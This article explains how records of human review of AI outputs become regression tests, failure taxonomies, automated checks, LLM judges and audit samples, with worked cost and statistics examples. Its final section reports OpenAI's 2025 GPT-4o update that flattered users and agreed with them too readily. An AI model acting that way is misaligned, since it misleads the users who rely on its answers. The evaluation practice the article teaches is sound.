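# Learning from human review: better tests, better policies, and which checks can be automated

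## How a record of human review becomes tests, rules and automated checks

In human review of AI, a person looks at what an AI system has produced or is about to do, and approves, rejects or edits it. For example, a support manager reads a chatbot's answers, or an engineer approves code that an AI agent wrote. Banks, hospitals and insurers have staff check cases that software has already sorted. Each recorded verdict on one case is a *reviewer decision*.

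A reviewer's decision settles the case at hand. Recording the decision and the reason for it also helps a team deal with mistakes that repeat. If the team knows that the same mistake turned up twelve times last month, it can test for it, change its written rules, or have a program catch it. Using a program can reduce the time and money spent on review, but errors can go unnoticed because nobody looks at the cases the program lets through.

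### One rejected answer

In an invented example, an online shop has a chatbot that answers customers and drafts refunds, and staff read every answer before it goes out. A customer wants to return a blender she bought in a clearance sale, and the chatbot drafts a reply promising a refund within five days. But the shop's *policy*, the written rules that its staff and software should follow, allows only store credit for clearance goods. The reviewer rejects the draft and types, "Promised cash on a clearance item. Policy is credit only."

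To reach that verdict she used the *trace*, the full record of the interaction: the customer's messages, the order the chatbot looked up, and the refund it drafted. Over the next month her colleagues rejected eleven more drafts, with notes like "wrong refund type" and "ignored the sale tag". Someone compared the notes, saw that they described the same problem in different words, and gave it a single name. A named kind of error that recurs across cases is a *failure mode*. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, call the list of such modes, with a count for each, a *failure taxonomy*.

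The shop can turn the blender case into a *regression test*, which it reruns after every change to check whether the old failure has come back. The test consists of the customer's message and her order, and the chatbot passes if it offers credit and promises no cash. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of such tests whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change, because any of these can alter the chatbot's answers even if the shop's code stays the same.

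Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests starting such a set with just 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, each clear enough that two experts would independently give the same verdict. It also recommends including both cases where the chatbot should do something and cases where it shouldn't. A chatbot that refused cash to everybody would pass a set made only of clearance orders, so the shop also needs full-price orders, where cash is the right answer. A single pass is weak evidence, because chatbots answer differently from run to run. One that gets a case right 75% of the time will pass three runs in a row only about 42% of the time.

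Sometimes the policy needs fixing, not the chatbot. Suppose a clearance blender arrives broken, and two reviewers disagree about whether the buyer should get cash back. The policy has no rule for faulty clearance goods, so the shop has to decide the right answer and add it to the policy before anyone can write a test.

An *automated check* is a program or model that approves, flags or blocks a case before any person looks at it. A few lines of code would be enough for the blender case. If the order has a clearance tag and the draft contains a cash refund, the code holds the draft and passes it to a person, which is called *escalation*. For a less clear-cut question, such as whether the chatbot was rude, the shop might use an *LLM judge*, a language model instructed to grade answers against a rule. Anthropic advises comparing the judge's grades closely with those of human experts and letting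 it answer "Unknown".

A check reduces reviewers' reading only if it can approve drafts as well as hold them back. Approved drafts then go straight to customers, so this kind of check needs more justification. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) propose turning reviewers' recurring corrections into automated checks, but they don't consider past agreement with reviewers enough to justify skipping review. They also require whoever writes the rule to state which cases it covers, which failures it does not look for, and how to reverse it. Their example rule automatically merges code changes that touch only documentation and pass the other checks. Changes to authentication or cryptography never qualify for automatic merging.

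### What to write down

None of this works if the shop's database holds only the word "approved" or "rejected". Bindschaedler and colleagues, writing about AI agents that take irreversible actions, point out that a log entry recording that Alice approved something does not identify which version she approved, or under which rules. Their records include a snapshot of the evidence, the reviewer's identity and credentials, the policy version and the time. For the shop, a useful record would look something like this.

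| What the record holds | In the blender case | What the shop loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| The case | The whole trace, including the draft refund | Any way to rebuild the case as a test |
| Evidence seen | The order page with its clearance tag | The difference between a careless reviewer and a screen that hid the tag |
| Verdict | Rejected, then edited to offer credit | The right answer to test against |
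| Reason | "Promised cash on a clearance item" | The pattern: twelve rejections stay twelve separate rejections |
| Policy version | The returns policy in force that day | A fair reading of old verdicts after the rules change |
| Reviewer and time | Who decided, when, and after how long | The chance to recheck one person's work |

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, asks for much of this in its guidance page *Human review*. It expects organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons, and to have a way of re-reviewing decisions if a reviewer turns out to be unreliable.

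Reviewers have less cause to explain an approval than a rejection. Yet an organisation will later want to cite bare approvals, and any other verdicts that just follow the software, as proof that a kind of case is safe to automate. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* includes a recruitment case study of a manager who glances at candidates whom a tool has scored "red" and then rejects them. The database would show a human decision because a person clicked the button, but the regulator counts it as solely automated. Even a large number of such rejections would not be evidence that the tool was right, because they mostly repeat its output.

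Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, wants organisations to sort reviews by what the reviewer did with the machine's output: caught an error, accepted an error, made a correct output wrong, or sent an unclear case for adjudication. Someone has to check the case again to find errors that the reviewer accepted or introduced.

### Misses and false alarms

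The shop has now widened its check to cover several failure modes. In one week the chatbot drafts 1,000 answers. To test the check, staff also carefully review every draft and find that 50 are bad.

| | Check holds the draft | Check passes the draft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad draft | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Good draft | 38 | 912 | 950 |

The *miss rate* is the share of bad cases that get through, here 5 of 50, or 10%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of good cases that the check wrongly holds, 38 of 950, or 4%. (Statisticians call these the false-negative and false-positive rates.) If the check produces a risk score, the shop also has to pick a *risk threshold*, above which drafts go to a person instead of going out automatically. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

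A percentage can mislead if readers don't know what it is a percentage of. Of the 917 drafts that passed, 5 were bad, or about 0.5%. Those same five drafts give a miss rate, the share of bad drafts that passed, of 10%. The first figure looks far better largely because most drafts were fine to begin with. If a check passed everything, only 5% of the passed drafts would be bad, but its miss rate would be 100%.

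Human reviewers miss things too, some of them very often. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, had 30 physicians read the same 319 reports of patients who did badly after leaving hospital and judge whether medical care was the cause. There was no answer key, so the researchers estimated each physician's accuracy from the pattern of agreement across all 30. Estimated miss rates ran from 7% to 94%, and false-alarm rates from 2% to 50%. Years since graduation and previous experience of peer review did not explain the differences. There was no case in which all 30 physicians blamed the care. Assigning blame from a case summary is much harder than spotting a clearance tag, so the shop can hope for lower miss rates, but it still needs to measure them rather than assume that human review is accurate.

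### How many cases to read

Two short calculations tell a team how far a given amount of review will get it. The first gives the chance of coming across a failure mode at all. If it affects a share *p* of cases, each randomly chosen case is free of it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* cases are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. So

chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

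If a failure occurs in 2% of answers, reading 100 traces gives about an 87% chance of seeing it at least once. If it occurs in 0.5% of answers, the chance is only about 39%, and the shop would have to read roughly 600 traces to raise it to 95%. Reading 100 traces will therefore reveal most of the common problems but miss many of the rare ones, some of which may be expensive.

The second calculation applies when reviewers have read *n* cases and found no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero. The highest rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* equals 0.05, which is close to 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. For 100 traces with no failures, the upper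 bound is about 3%. By Lonkar's exact version of the formula, lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 2,995 cases with no failures.

Both formulas assume a random sample of independent cases. A hundred traces from the first morning of one sale are closer to a single observation repeated, and Lonkar warns of the same problem with invoices that share a supplier's template. The formulas also assume that reviewers recognise the failure whenever they see it. If reviewers miss 30% of instances, they catch a 2% failure mode in only 1.4% of cases, and the 87% chance above drops to about 76%.

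### When a check costs less than a reviewer

Whether to let the check approve drafts by itself depends partly on cost. If it does, the cost is the number of errors it misses times the harm each one does, plus the cost of any remaining review. If people review every draft instead, the cost is the number of errors they miss times the same harm, plus the cost of all that review.

Suppose a bad answer costs the shop $40 and a review costs $1. In ordinary work, reviewers miss 20% of bad drafts. If they read all 1,000 drafts, 10 of the 50 bad ones reach customers, which costs $400 in harm and $1,000 in reviewing, or $1,400 in total. With the check in place, they read only the 83 drafts it holds. The check lets 5 bad drafts through, and the reviewers miss 9 of the 45 it holds. Those 14 bad answers cost $560 and the reviewing costs $83, for a total of $643.

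So automation is much cheaper here, even though more bad answers reach customers, because each bad answer does little harm. At $400 per bad answer, the check would cost $5,683 and the reviewers $5,000, so the shop should keep its reviewers. The two cost the same at about $229 per bad answer. These figures leave out the cost of reviewers wrongly rejecting good drafts, which would shift the comparison slightly towards the check. Unfortunately, the harm is the number the shop knows least about. The cost of a review is easy to calculate. *LLM Performance Predictors (2026)*, a study of content moderation, multiplies review time by the reviewers' hourly rate.

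The same logic works for a single case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that a system should escalate when its chance of being right falls below 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as a review, the line is at 75%. Their rule treats the person's answer as correct. Lonkar drops that assumption and subtracts the chance *r* that the case is still wrong after review, so that review pays only when

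chance of being right < 1 − *r* − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error).

In the shop, 10 drafts in 1,000 are still wrong after ordinary review, so *r* is about 1%. A review costs $1 and an error costs $40, and dividing the first by the second gives another 2.5%. Subtracting both percentages from 100% puts the line at 96.5%. The chatbot is right 95% of the time, which is below the line, so reviewing all 1,000 drafts costs less ($1,400) than reviewing none ($2,000).

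To apply the rule case by case, the shop needs a credible estimate of the chance that each draft is right, and it can't accept the model's own estimate unchecked. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred eight language models' estimates of their own accuracy on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. The models, since superseded, were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97% depending on the model, while their real accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. The shop can check such estimates against a file of past reviewer decisions.

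### What counts as low-risk

Organisations usually want to automate the low-risk cases first. In Lonkar's "restricted automation" tier, software accepts only categories that the organisation has named as low-risk in advance, and people get the uncertain and critical ones. How bad an error would be, and whether anyone could correct it afterwards, matter as much as how likely it is, so a category may still not be low-risk even if the model is nearly always right about it.

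How often a policy makes errors can be a poor guide to how much harm they do. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) replayed fraud-screening rules on historical payments, including two days of European card transactions. Among the card payments that the rules approved automatically, fraud's share of the total value was about three times its share of the number of transactions, so only counting errors would have made the policy look safer than it was.

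Some mistakes are easier to reverse than others. If the chatbot wrongly offers store credit to a customer who was due cash, the shop can apologise and pay. Cash sent by mistake is harder to recover. If the chatbot tells someone that a blender with a scorched cord is safe to use, the mistake may be impossible to correct. Bindschaedler and colleagues require approval only for actions with irreversible effects outside the system.

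In principle, the cost comparison could include a very large figure for the harm and a very small one for its probability, but nobody has good numbers for either. Ruling out an error rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 cases without an error, and for the scorched cord even one in a thousand might be far too many. It is more sensible for the shop to have people handle safety questions, whatever the result of the comparison, and to automate questions like "where is my parcel?"

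### Auditing what nobody sees

Once the check approves drafts by itself, the shop's review records cover only the drafts it holds. They don't include the five bad drafts that pass each week, unless a customer complains. In the two-by-two table above, the shop can still fill in the column of held drafts but not the column of passed drafts, so it can't calculate the miss rate. The remedy is an *audit sample*, in which people keep reviewing a random share of the cases that the software handles automatically. The share must be random because if staff pick drafts that look suspicious, they may find more errors, but they can't work out from them how many they missed.

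A small weekly audit would take months to show that the check was working well. A 5% sample of the 917 passed drafts is 46 a week, and if 5 of the 917 were bad, the auditors would find one about every four weeks. A week in which they find none shows only that the error rate among passed drafts is probably below 3/46, or 6.5%, and that limit is higher than the chatbot's 5% error rate with no check at all.

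*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses audit results to adjust which AI decisions people review. Each decision comes with a confidence score. A person always reviews decisions below a threshold, and reviews those above it with a small fixed probability. If that probability is 5%, each error found above the threshold represents about twenty, so the method gives it twenty times the weight and raises the threshold, which sends more cases to people. An error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. The researchers prove that, as long as errors keep occurring at a steady rate, the share of errors that escape review settles at the user's chosen target. This holds even if the confidence scores are poor, though people then have to review more cases.

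The proof assumes that auditors correct every error they look at, which the physicians' results make doubtful. Auditors in the shop would also read almost only good drafts, which can cause *approval fatigue*, the fall in attention after many routine approvals. If they miss 20% of the bad drafts, the audit will understate the check's errors by 20%. A second, independent reading of part of the sample would help the shop estimate how many errors its auditors miss.

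Audits also use up time that automation was supposed to free. Deng simulated this on a set of e-commerce payments, where an action could become automatic only after enough audits had shown its error rate to be under a limit. With 5% of cases audited, people reviewed 27.0% of all payments, because evidence built up slowly and more cases stayed manual in the meantime. At 10%, the total fell to 23.2%. At 20% and 30%, it rose to 29.5% and 37.6% because the audits themselves added so much review.

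One decision record from that simulation has 6,643 audits, 85 of which found errors. The error rate is 1.3%, with an upper bound of 1.9%, which is below the 2% limit, so automatic approval could go ahead. But the audits were 15 days old on average, and fraudsters change their methods. Deng proves that without some assumption about how fast the risk can change, past audits guarantee nothing about today's cases. The procedure could automate 84.4% of the payments if the error rate was assumed to be constant, but only 5.4% if it was assumed that the rate could rise by up to 0.05 percentage points a day.

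## Reading a chatbot's transcripts to decide what to test

The online shop had a written returns policy, so its reviewers could tell that the blender reply was wrong. A team with a new chatbot often has no written rules like these, and may not know what mistakes the chatbot makes. Many teams start with a dashboard of ready-made scores for qualities like "helpfulness". *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025), which draws on consulting work for more than 30 companies, describes teams that celebrated a 10% rise in such a score while their users still struggled with basic tasks. Husain and Shreya Shankar, who together teach a course on testing AI products, tell teams to read transcripts before deciding what to measure. They call this *error analysis*.

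### From notes to a count

The team first collects traces from different kinds of users and tasks. It should pick some of them at random, because any deliberate selection favours problems the team already knows how to look for. One person who understands the subject and the users, such as a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents, then reads the traces and writes a short free-form note on what went wrong in each.

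Husain and Shankar recommend that beginners note only the first failure in a trace, since an early error often causes the later ones. The podcast How I AI gives an example from Nurture Boss, a company whose AI assistant answers enquiries about renting apartments. A user wrote, "What's up to four month rent?" The assistant took this as a question about special offers instead of asking what the person meant, and this misreading affected the rest of the conversation. A reviewer who listed every bad reply that followed would count one mistake several times.

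Reviewers don't need a scoring guide at this stage. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, the collected advice from the course, warns that people who are ticking off items overlook problems that aren't on the list. It also tells reviewers to record problems that aren't the model's fault. If a support chatbot says an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, reviewers note the missing link, even if the chatbot was never given a way to fetch one. The team looks for causes only after deciding which problems matter most, so that reviewers can read more traces.

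Next, the team sorts the notes into groups of similar failures, names each group and counts the failures in it. These groups make up the failure taxonomy. A language model can propose the groups, but someone has to check them. For example, a model might put "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" together under "login issues", although the first is a stability problem and the second is a speed problem. The team keeps reading until new traces stop revealing new failure modes or changing the existing ones. Qualitative researchers call that point *theoretical saturation*.

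### Thirty traces by hand, then an agent

*How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) suggests starting with a pool of about 100 traces and annotating at least the first 30 without AI help. If an agent suggests problems too early, its guesses can bias the reviewer, who may then miss failures that take product knowledge to spot. The notes on those first traces also show the agent what this reviewer considers bad. The agent then searches the remaining traces for similar failures, and the reviewer accepts, rejects or corrects each suggestion.

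The reviewer therefore no longer has to read all 100 traces in order. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that goes further by updating the taxonomy while the reviewer is still annotating, going back over earlier traces whenever a new pattern appears, and using the labels so far to choose which traces the reviewer should read next.

This saves a lot of reading, but it can miss rare failures. A failure that affects 2% of conversations has only a 45% chance of appearing in the first 30 random traces, and an agent told to find more of the same may never look for it. The agent's picks also can't show how common a failure is, because that takes randomly chosen traces, as with the shop's audits. The figures of 30 and 100 are rules of thumb from practice, not experimental results, and the course notes describe their advice as sharp opinions, not universal truths.

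### What the count changed at Nurture Boss

Nurture Boss is the best-documented example of the method. Its founder's team built a simple viewer that showed each conversation next to a box for notes. They put the conversations in a spreadsheet, one per row, and used a language model to draft a taxonomy of failure modes from the notes. They then labeled each row with its failure modes and counted them. Three problems made up more than 60% of the failures: the chatbot lost track of the conversation, failed to hand the user over to a person, or had trouble with rescheduling.

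Much of the rescheduling trouble involved dates. When users said things like "let's schedule a tour two weeks from now", the assistant got the date wrong 66% of the time. The team sorted the date errors into types, wrote tests for them and used the tests to measure each change. According to Husain, the success rate rose from 33% to 95%.

That is a big improvement, and chance is unlikely to explain it unless the samples were tiny. But the 95% is uncertain because Husain, who worked on the project, doesn't say how many conversations it was based on. If it meant 19 successes out of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. He also doesn't say whether the team measured it on new conversations or on tests built from the old failures. This matters because an assistant could learn to handle "two weeks from now" and still fail on "the Friday after Thanksgiving".

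The case better supports the counting itself. The team found so many problems that it needed several weeks to fix them, and it knew which to fix first.

### Fix it, check it with code, build a judge, or keep a person

Not every failure mode needs an automated check. The table applies the choices to a leasing assistant. All its failures are invented except those involving dates and handovers.

| What the reviewer finds | Response | What it takes |
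|---|---|---|
| Replies run to five paragraphs, and nobody ever asked for short ones | Fix the instructions | One more line in the prompt |
| The assistant books a tour for the wrong day | Code check | A few passing and failing examples for each rule |
| The assistant keeps talking when it should hand over to a person | LLM judge | 100 to 200 labelled examples, then regular upkeep |
| An applicant asks for changes to a flat because of a disability | A person decides | Staff time on every such request |

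Many apparent model failures are outputs that go against preferences nobody wrote down. *Should I build automated evaluators for every failure mode I find?* (hamel.dev, 2025) therefore recommends fixing the prompt first and automating checks only for failures that persist.

Code is the next easiest option, and it works best when it checks what happened instead of what the chatbot wrote. If someone asks for a tour "two weeks from now", a program can add fourteen days to the date of the message and compare the result with the calendar entry. The wording of the chatbot's confirmation doesn't affect the result, and nobody has to label hundreds of examples to verify the program.

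An LLM judge is for failures that no simple rule can identify, such as not transferring a frustrated tenant who needed a person. It needs labelled examples, weekly maintenance, and time from engineers, product managers and experts, so it makes sense only for problems the team will work on repeatedly. hamel.dev advises building a separate judge for each failure mode, because a single judge for every failure is hard to align with human reviewers, and its verdicts give the team little to act on.

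People should still make some decisions even if the team could build an automated judge, for example when a mistake could do serious harm or when experts may disagree about the right answer. If experts disagree, the team has to settle its policy first, as the shop did with the faulty blender.

### People change their standards as they read

Even a single reviewer's idea of a bad answer can change during grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed this while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write checks for a chatbot's output (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024). EvalGen proposes criteria, generates several candidate checks for each one, and keeps those that best match the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades.

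The researchers watched nine experienced practitioners use it for up to 40 minutes each. They worked with 100 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each in a sentence, leaving out hashtags.

Two participants at first failed any output in which the model picked out something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Participants also interpreted the rule about hashtags differently. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant thought the model should leave Nike out, while another wanted Nike listed without the symbol. EvalGen gave them both the same code, which looked for the "#" character. It matched the second person's grades but not the first's, and more grading could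 not have fixed that, because every candidate check was based on the same interpretation of the rule.

Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading. One participant twice gave a failing grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. On a scale of 1 to 7, the nine participants rated how well the finished checks matched their own grades. Their ratings ranged from 1 to 6, with an average of 3.8.

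Answering the hashtag question improved the rule by filling a gap in the instructions. The change in the proper-noun case is harder to judge, because the participants may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may just have got used to a model that kept breaking it. A team can later tell which happened only if the reviewer writes down why the rule changed.

The same paper also compared EvalGen with an automatic system that chose its own criteria. One test used 100 product descriptions, 49 of them bad. With criteria picked by a person and 16 graded examples, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while the automatic system's nine checks caught 49%. Each set also wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions, far too many for everyday use. In the other test, on summaries of medical calls, both systems caught only a third of the bad outputs, so having a person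 choose the criteria helped in one of the two tests.

Later accounts from practice fit the 2024 finding, although nobody seems to have repeated the study on a larger scale. In 2025 Husain described a project at Honeycomb, a software company whose assistant turns plain English into database queries. Phillip Carter, the expert who graded the queries, realised from reading the model's reasoning that he had been judging some edge cases inconsistently. After three rounds of revision, the LLM judge agreed with him more than 90% of the time. The 2026 annotation tool addresses this inconsistency by rechecking old traces when the reviewer describes a new kind of failure. A team without such a tool has to regrade its old examples by hand after changing a rule, or it will test its judge against grades based on two different standards.

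### Testing the judge on answers it hasn't seen

Agreement above 90% sounds reassuring, but if 90% of the outputs are good, a judge that passes everything will reach 90% too. The team needs two separate figures:

- The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of truly passing outputs that the judge passes. It equals 1 minus the false-alarm rate.
- The *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of truly failing outputs that the judge fails. It equals 1 minus the miss rate.

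A judge's accuracy on correct work can differ widely from its accuracy on incorrect work. Researchers at AICET, an educational-technology centre at the National University of Singapore, had 14 language models judge the feedback that the same 14 models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by school pupils. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports that the judges recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback as correct, but less than 25% of the incorrect feedback as incorrect.

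To measure the two rates fairly, Husain and Shankar divide the 100 to 200 labelled examples into three sets. Between 10% and 20% are training examples, which may appear in the judge's prompt. Another 40% to 45% are development examples, which the team uses to compare the judge's verdicts with the expert's, rewriting the prompt where they differ. The rest are test examples, which the team doesn't use until the prompt is final. Each rewrite fits the prompt more closely to the development examples, so the judge's score on them gradually becomes too high. Ideally, the development and test sets each have 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures.

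All this assumes the expert's labels are correct. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* warns that human annotators tired from looking at hundreds of samples can miss as many as half of all defects. If the expert passes bad outputs, a judge that correctly fails them will appear to be raising false alarms.

### Correcting the pass rate

Suppose the judge now grades thousands of new conversations and passes 80% of them. The share that were actually good may differ, because the judge fails some good conversations and passes some bad ones. If the team knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate the true share from the 80%.

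Let *t* be the true pass rate. The judge passes a share TPR of the good outputs and a share 1 − TNR of the bad ones, so

observed rate = TPR × *t* + (1 − TNR) × (1 − *t*).

Solving this for *t* gives

true rate = (observed + TNR − 1) ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1).

The formula dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8, an observed pass rate of 80% becomes (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 86%. At that rate, about 857 of 1,000 conversations are good and 143 are bad. The judge passes 90% of the good ones, which is 771, and 20% of the bad ones, which is 29, for a total of 800, or the observed 80%.

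The TPR and TNR are easy to mix up. The formula counts a passing output as "positive", but hamel.dev's advice on validating judges uses "positive" for an output that contains an error, which swaps the two rates. Putting them into the formula in the wrong order would give a true pass rate of 100%.

In this example the judge made the chatbot look worse than it was, but it can also make a chatbot look better. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that raw scores are too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones. This judge overstates true pass rates below 67% and understates those above it. A chatbot that is right 40% of the time would score 48%. If the team then improved it to 86%, the score would rise to 80%, so a 46-point improvement would look like a 32-point one.

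The correction removes the bias, but the pass rate is still quite uncertain because the team has only estimated the TPR and TNR. Suppose the estimates came from 40 passing and 40 failing test examples, and the judge then graded 1,000 conversations. Lee and colleagues' formula for the margin of error would put the true pass rate between about 75% and 100%. Having the judge grade a million conversations would hardly narrow that range, since most of the uncertainty comes from having only 80 human labels.

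If the expert had graded 80 random conversations without the judge, the margin would have been narrower, at about 8 points either way. So a judge is a poor way to measure a pass rate once. It becomes worthwhile if the team measures the pass rate every week and can reuse the same 80 labels, or if it needs a verdict on each conversation. More labels also narrow the margin. Lee and colleagues show that when most outputs are good, as here, extra passing examples narrow it more than extra failing ones.

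Reusing the labels is safe only while the judge's error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the same correction and lists this assumption among its limitations. It measured the error rates on 164 pairs of items and assumed they held for all 65,704.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly the assumption can fail when a team compares two models. In the study, LLM judges graded two small models on exam questions with known answers. On the biology questions, one judge's TPR and TNR added up to 1.38 for one model's answers but only 1.09 for the other's, where random guessing would give 1. In one comparison, the correction used the same error rates for both models and confidently ranked the better model below the worse one.

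Weak judges cause so much trouble because the correction divides by TPR + TNR − 1, and the closer that is to zero, the more it magnifies any error in the other numbers. With a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, roughly the limits that AICET found, a judge would pass 75% of outputs if every one were bad and 96% if every one were good. Because that range is only 21 points, an error of one point in the observed rate would shift the corrected rate by almost five. ai-evals-course's *judgy*, a small program that does the calculation and adds a confidence interval, warns that the method may not apply if the TPR and TNR don't add up to more than 1. In practice, their sum should be well above 1. The team should label some of the new model's outputs whenever it changes the chatbot's model, before trusting the corrected figure.

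### From a recorded failure to a closed case

Pass rates show how the chatbot is doing overall, but someone also has to follow each failure until it is fixed. Meng (2026), in *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, sets out a procedure for doing this with a digital receptionist in the lobby of an international financial institution. The receptionist answers visitors in Mandarin, Cantonese and English, on a screen and aloud, so other people in the lobby can see and hear its mistakes.

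Meng tested the chatbot with 27 questions in each of the three languages. An LLM judge scored the 81 answers out of 24, and the average was 23.15. A team that looked only at the average would probably have missed the weak answers. On one emotionally charged question, the English answer got 24 points and the Cantonese answer 15. Four answers scored below 20, yet the judge labelled three of them "excellent". It also gave all 81 answers full marks for consistency between languages, because it was given each answer separately and couldn't compare them. Meng therefore uses the judge only to sort answers. Those with low scores, risk labels below "excellent" or large gaps between languages become candidates for human review.

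A failure then goes through four steps:

1. **Mark.** The team records the question, the language, the type of topic, the model and prompt versions, the score and the reviewer's notes.
2. **Patch.** It finds the smallest change that could fix the problem, such as one line of the prompt, and links the change to the failure.
3. **Regress.** It reruns the original question, similar questions on the same type of topic, and the versions in the other languages.
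4. **Close.** It closes the case only when the failure has stayed away for at least three reruns in a row and the repair has caused no related failures.

The third step is the most useful, because a team that reran only the Cantonese question might not notice that its repair had spoiled the English answer. Three clean reruns are still fairly weak evidence, since a chatbot's answers vary from run to run. Meng calls three reruns a compromise between cost and confidence, and has not yet tested whether the procedure reduces failures. For a serious failure, a team would do better to run the question many times in each round.

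Closed cases stay in the regression tests, but hamel.dev suggests running a test less often, or retiring it, once it always passes, starting with expensive LLM judges. Reviewers have to keep reading transcripts, because new features and new users bring new mistakes. hamel.dev's *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) recommends reviewing at least 100 fresh traces in each cycle, typically every two to four weeks, plus 10 to 20 unusual ones a week in between. It also recommends a new analysis after any incident or surge in complaints.

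### Failures that a team can't afford to wait for

The methods described so far start from a failure that has already happened. *Should I practice eval-driven development?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) argues that teams should write tests for errors they discover, not errors they imagine, because a chatbot can go wrong in endless ways and a team that tries to guess them will waste effort on tests that make no difference to users. But a rare failure may not appear in any sample of ordinary size, and somebody could get hurt the first time it appears.

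Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* with an example from driving. In 2023 a car with an automated driving system was in a fatal crash with a parked fire engine that had its lights on. The researchers found no later reports of such crashes and infer that the developer fixed that specific problem. In 2025 the same system was in what they describe as a potentially fatal crash with a parked school bus that also had its lights on. They argue that the developer should have treated the fire engine as one instance of a wider requirement to stop for public-service vehicles parked in traffic with people nearby.

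They also calculate how long it takes to fix failures one at a time. Suppose 1,000 different situations make a system fail, one of them comes up at random each round, and an attempted repair works half the time. Fixing them all would take about 15,000 rounds on average, including 2,000 for the last one alone, because the team has to wait for it to come up. Now suppose the situations fall into 100 groups of ten, each with a common cause. Even if an attempt to fix a whole group works only one time in ten, the job takes about 5,200 rounds on average. Fixing failures one at a time would probably take even longer in practice, since the worst situations are often much less common than the rest. But the advantage of fixing groups disappears if the situations in a group have less in common than the team thought.

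This is a good argument for writing broader tests after a failure, much as Meng reruns neighbouring questions. But the developer still has to wait for a failure, because even in Chang and colleagues' model the developer notices each group only when one of its members goes wrong.

To avoid waiting for problems to appear in transcripts, a team has to construct test cases deliberately. For software in regulated fields such as clinical research, Zhou proposes separate tests for six kinds of risk: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, leaks of private data, unfair treatment of some groups, changes in behaviour after updates, and deliberate misuse. For example, an assistant built to explain how clinical software works should decline to recommend a treatment, and a tester can ask it for one before a doctor does.

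For the leasing assistant, a tester could send two enquiries that are identical except that one mentions young children, and check that both people hear about the same flats. American law forbids landlords to turn families away, so the team already knows the right answer and need not wait for a complaint. Husain and Shankar also accept writing a test in advance when the constraint is already known, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Reading transcripts is a sensible way to find ordinary quality problems, which are hard to guess and do little damage before they are found. Tests for serious harms should exist before launch, because those harms are often easy to list and someone may be hurt before they show up in transcripts.

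A language model can help write the test cases, but asking it for "test questions" produces bland, repetitive ones. For Rechat, a company that makes software for estate agents, Husain listed four tasks, four situations (including searches that match no property) and four types of customer, then had a model write realistic requests for the combinations. Each request had to produce the situation it was meant to test, so searches meant to find nothing were checked against the database.

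Constructed cases show whether a chatbot can fail in a certain way, but not how often it will. According to hamel.dev, they are also least reliable in medicine, law and emergency response, where they tend to lack the awkward details of real cases. A rare failure can do the most damage in those fields, so experts in them should write the cases or at least check them.

Results for serious failures also need to be kept separate from the rest. If a chatbot passes 98 out of 100 tests, the two failures might be a clumsy greeting and a leaked medical record. hamel.dev suggests reporting one pass rate for failures a team can tolerate and another for those that should block a release.

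## OpenAI's 2025 sycophancy failure: reviewers noticed what the tests did not measure

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which AI researchers call *sycophancy*. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, and early users seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, but it had no release test to check whether a new model followed that rule.

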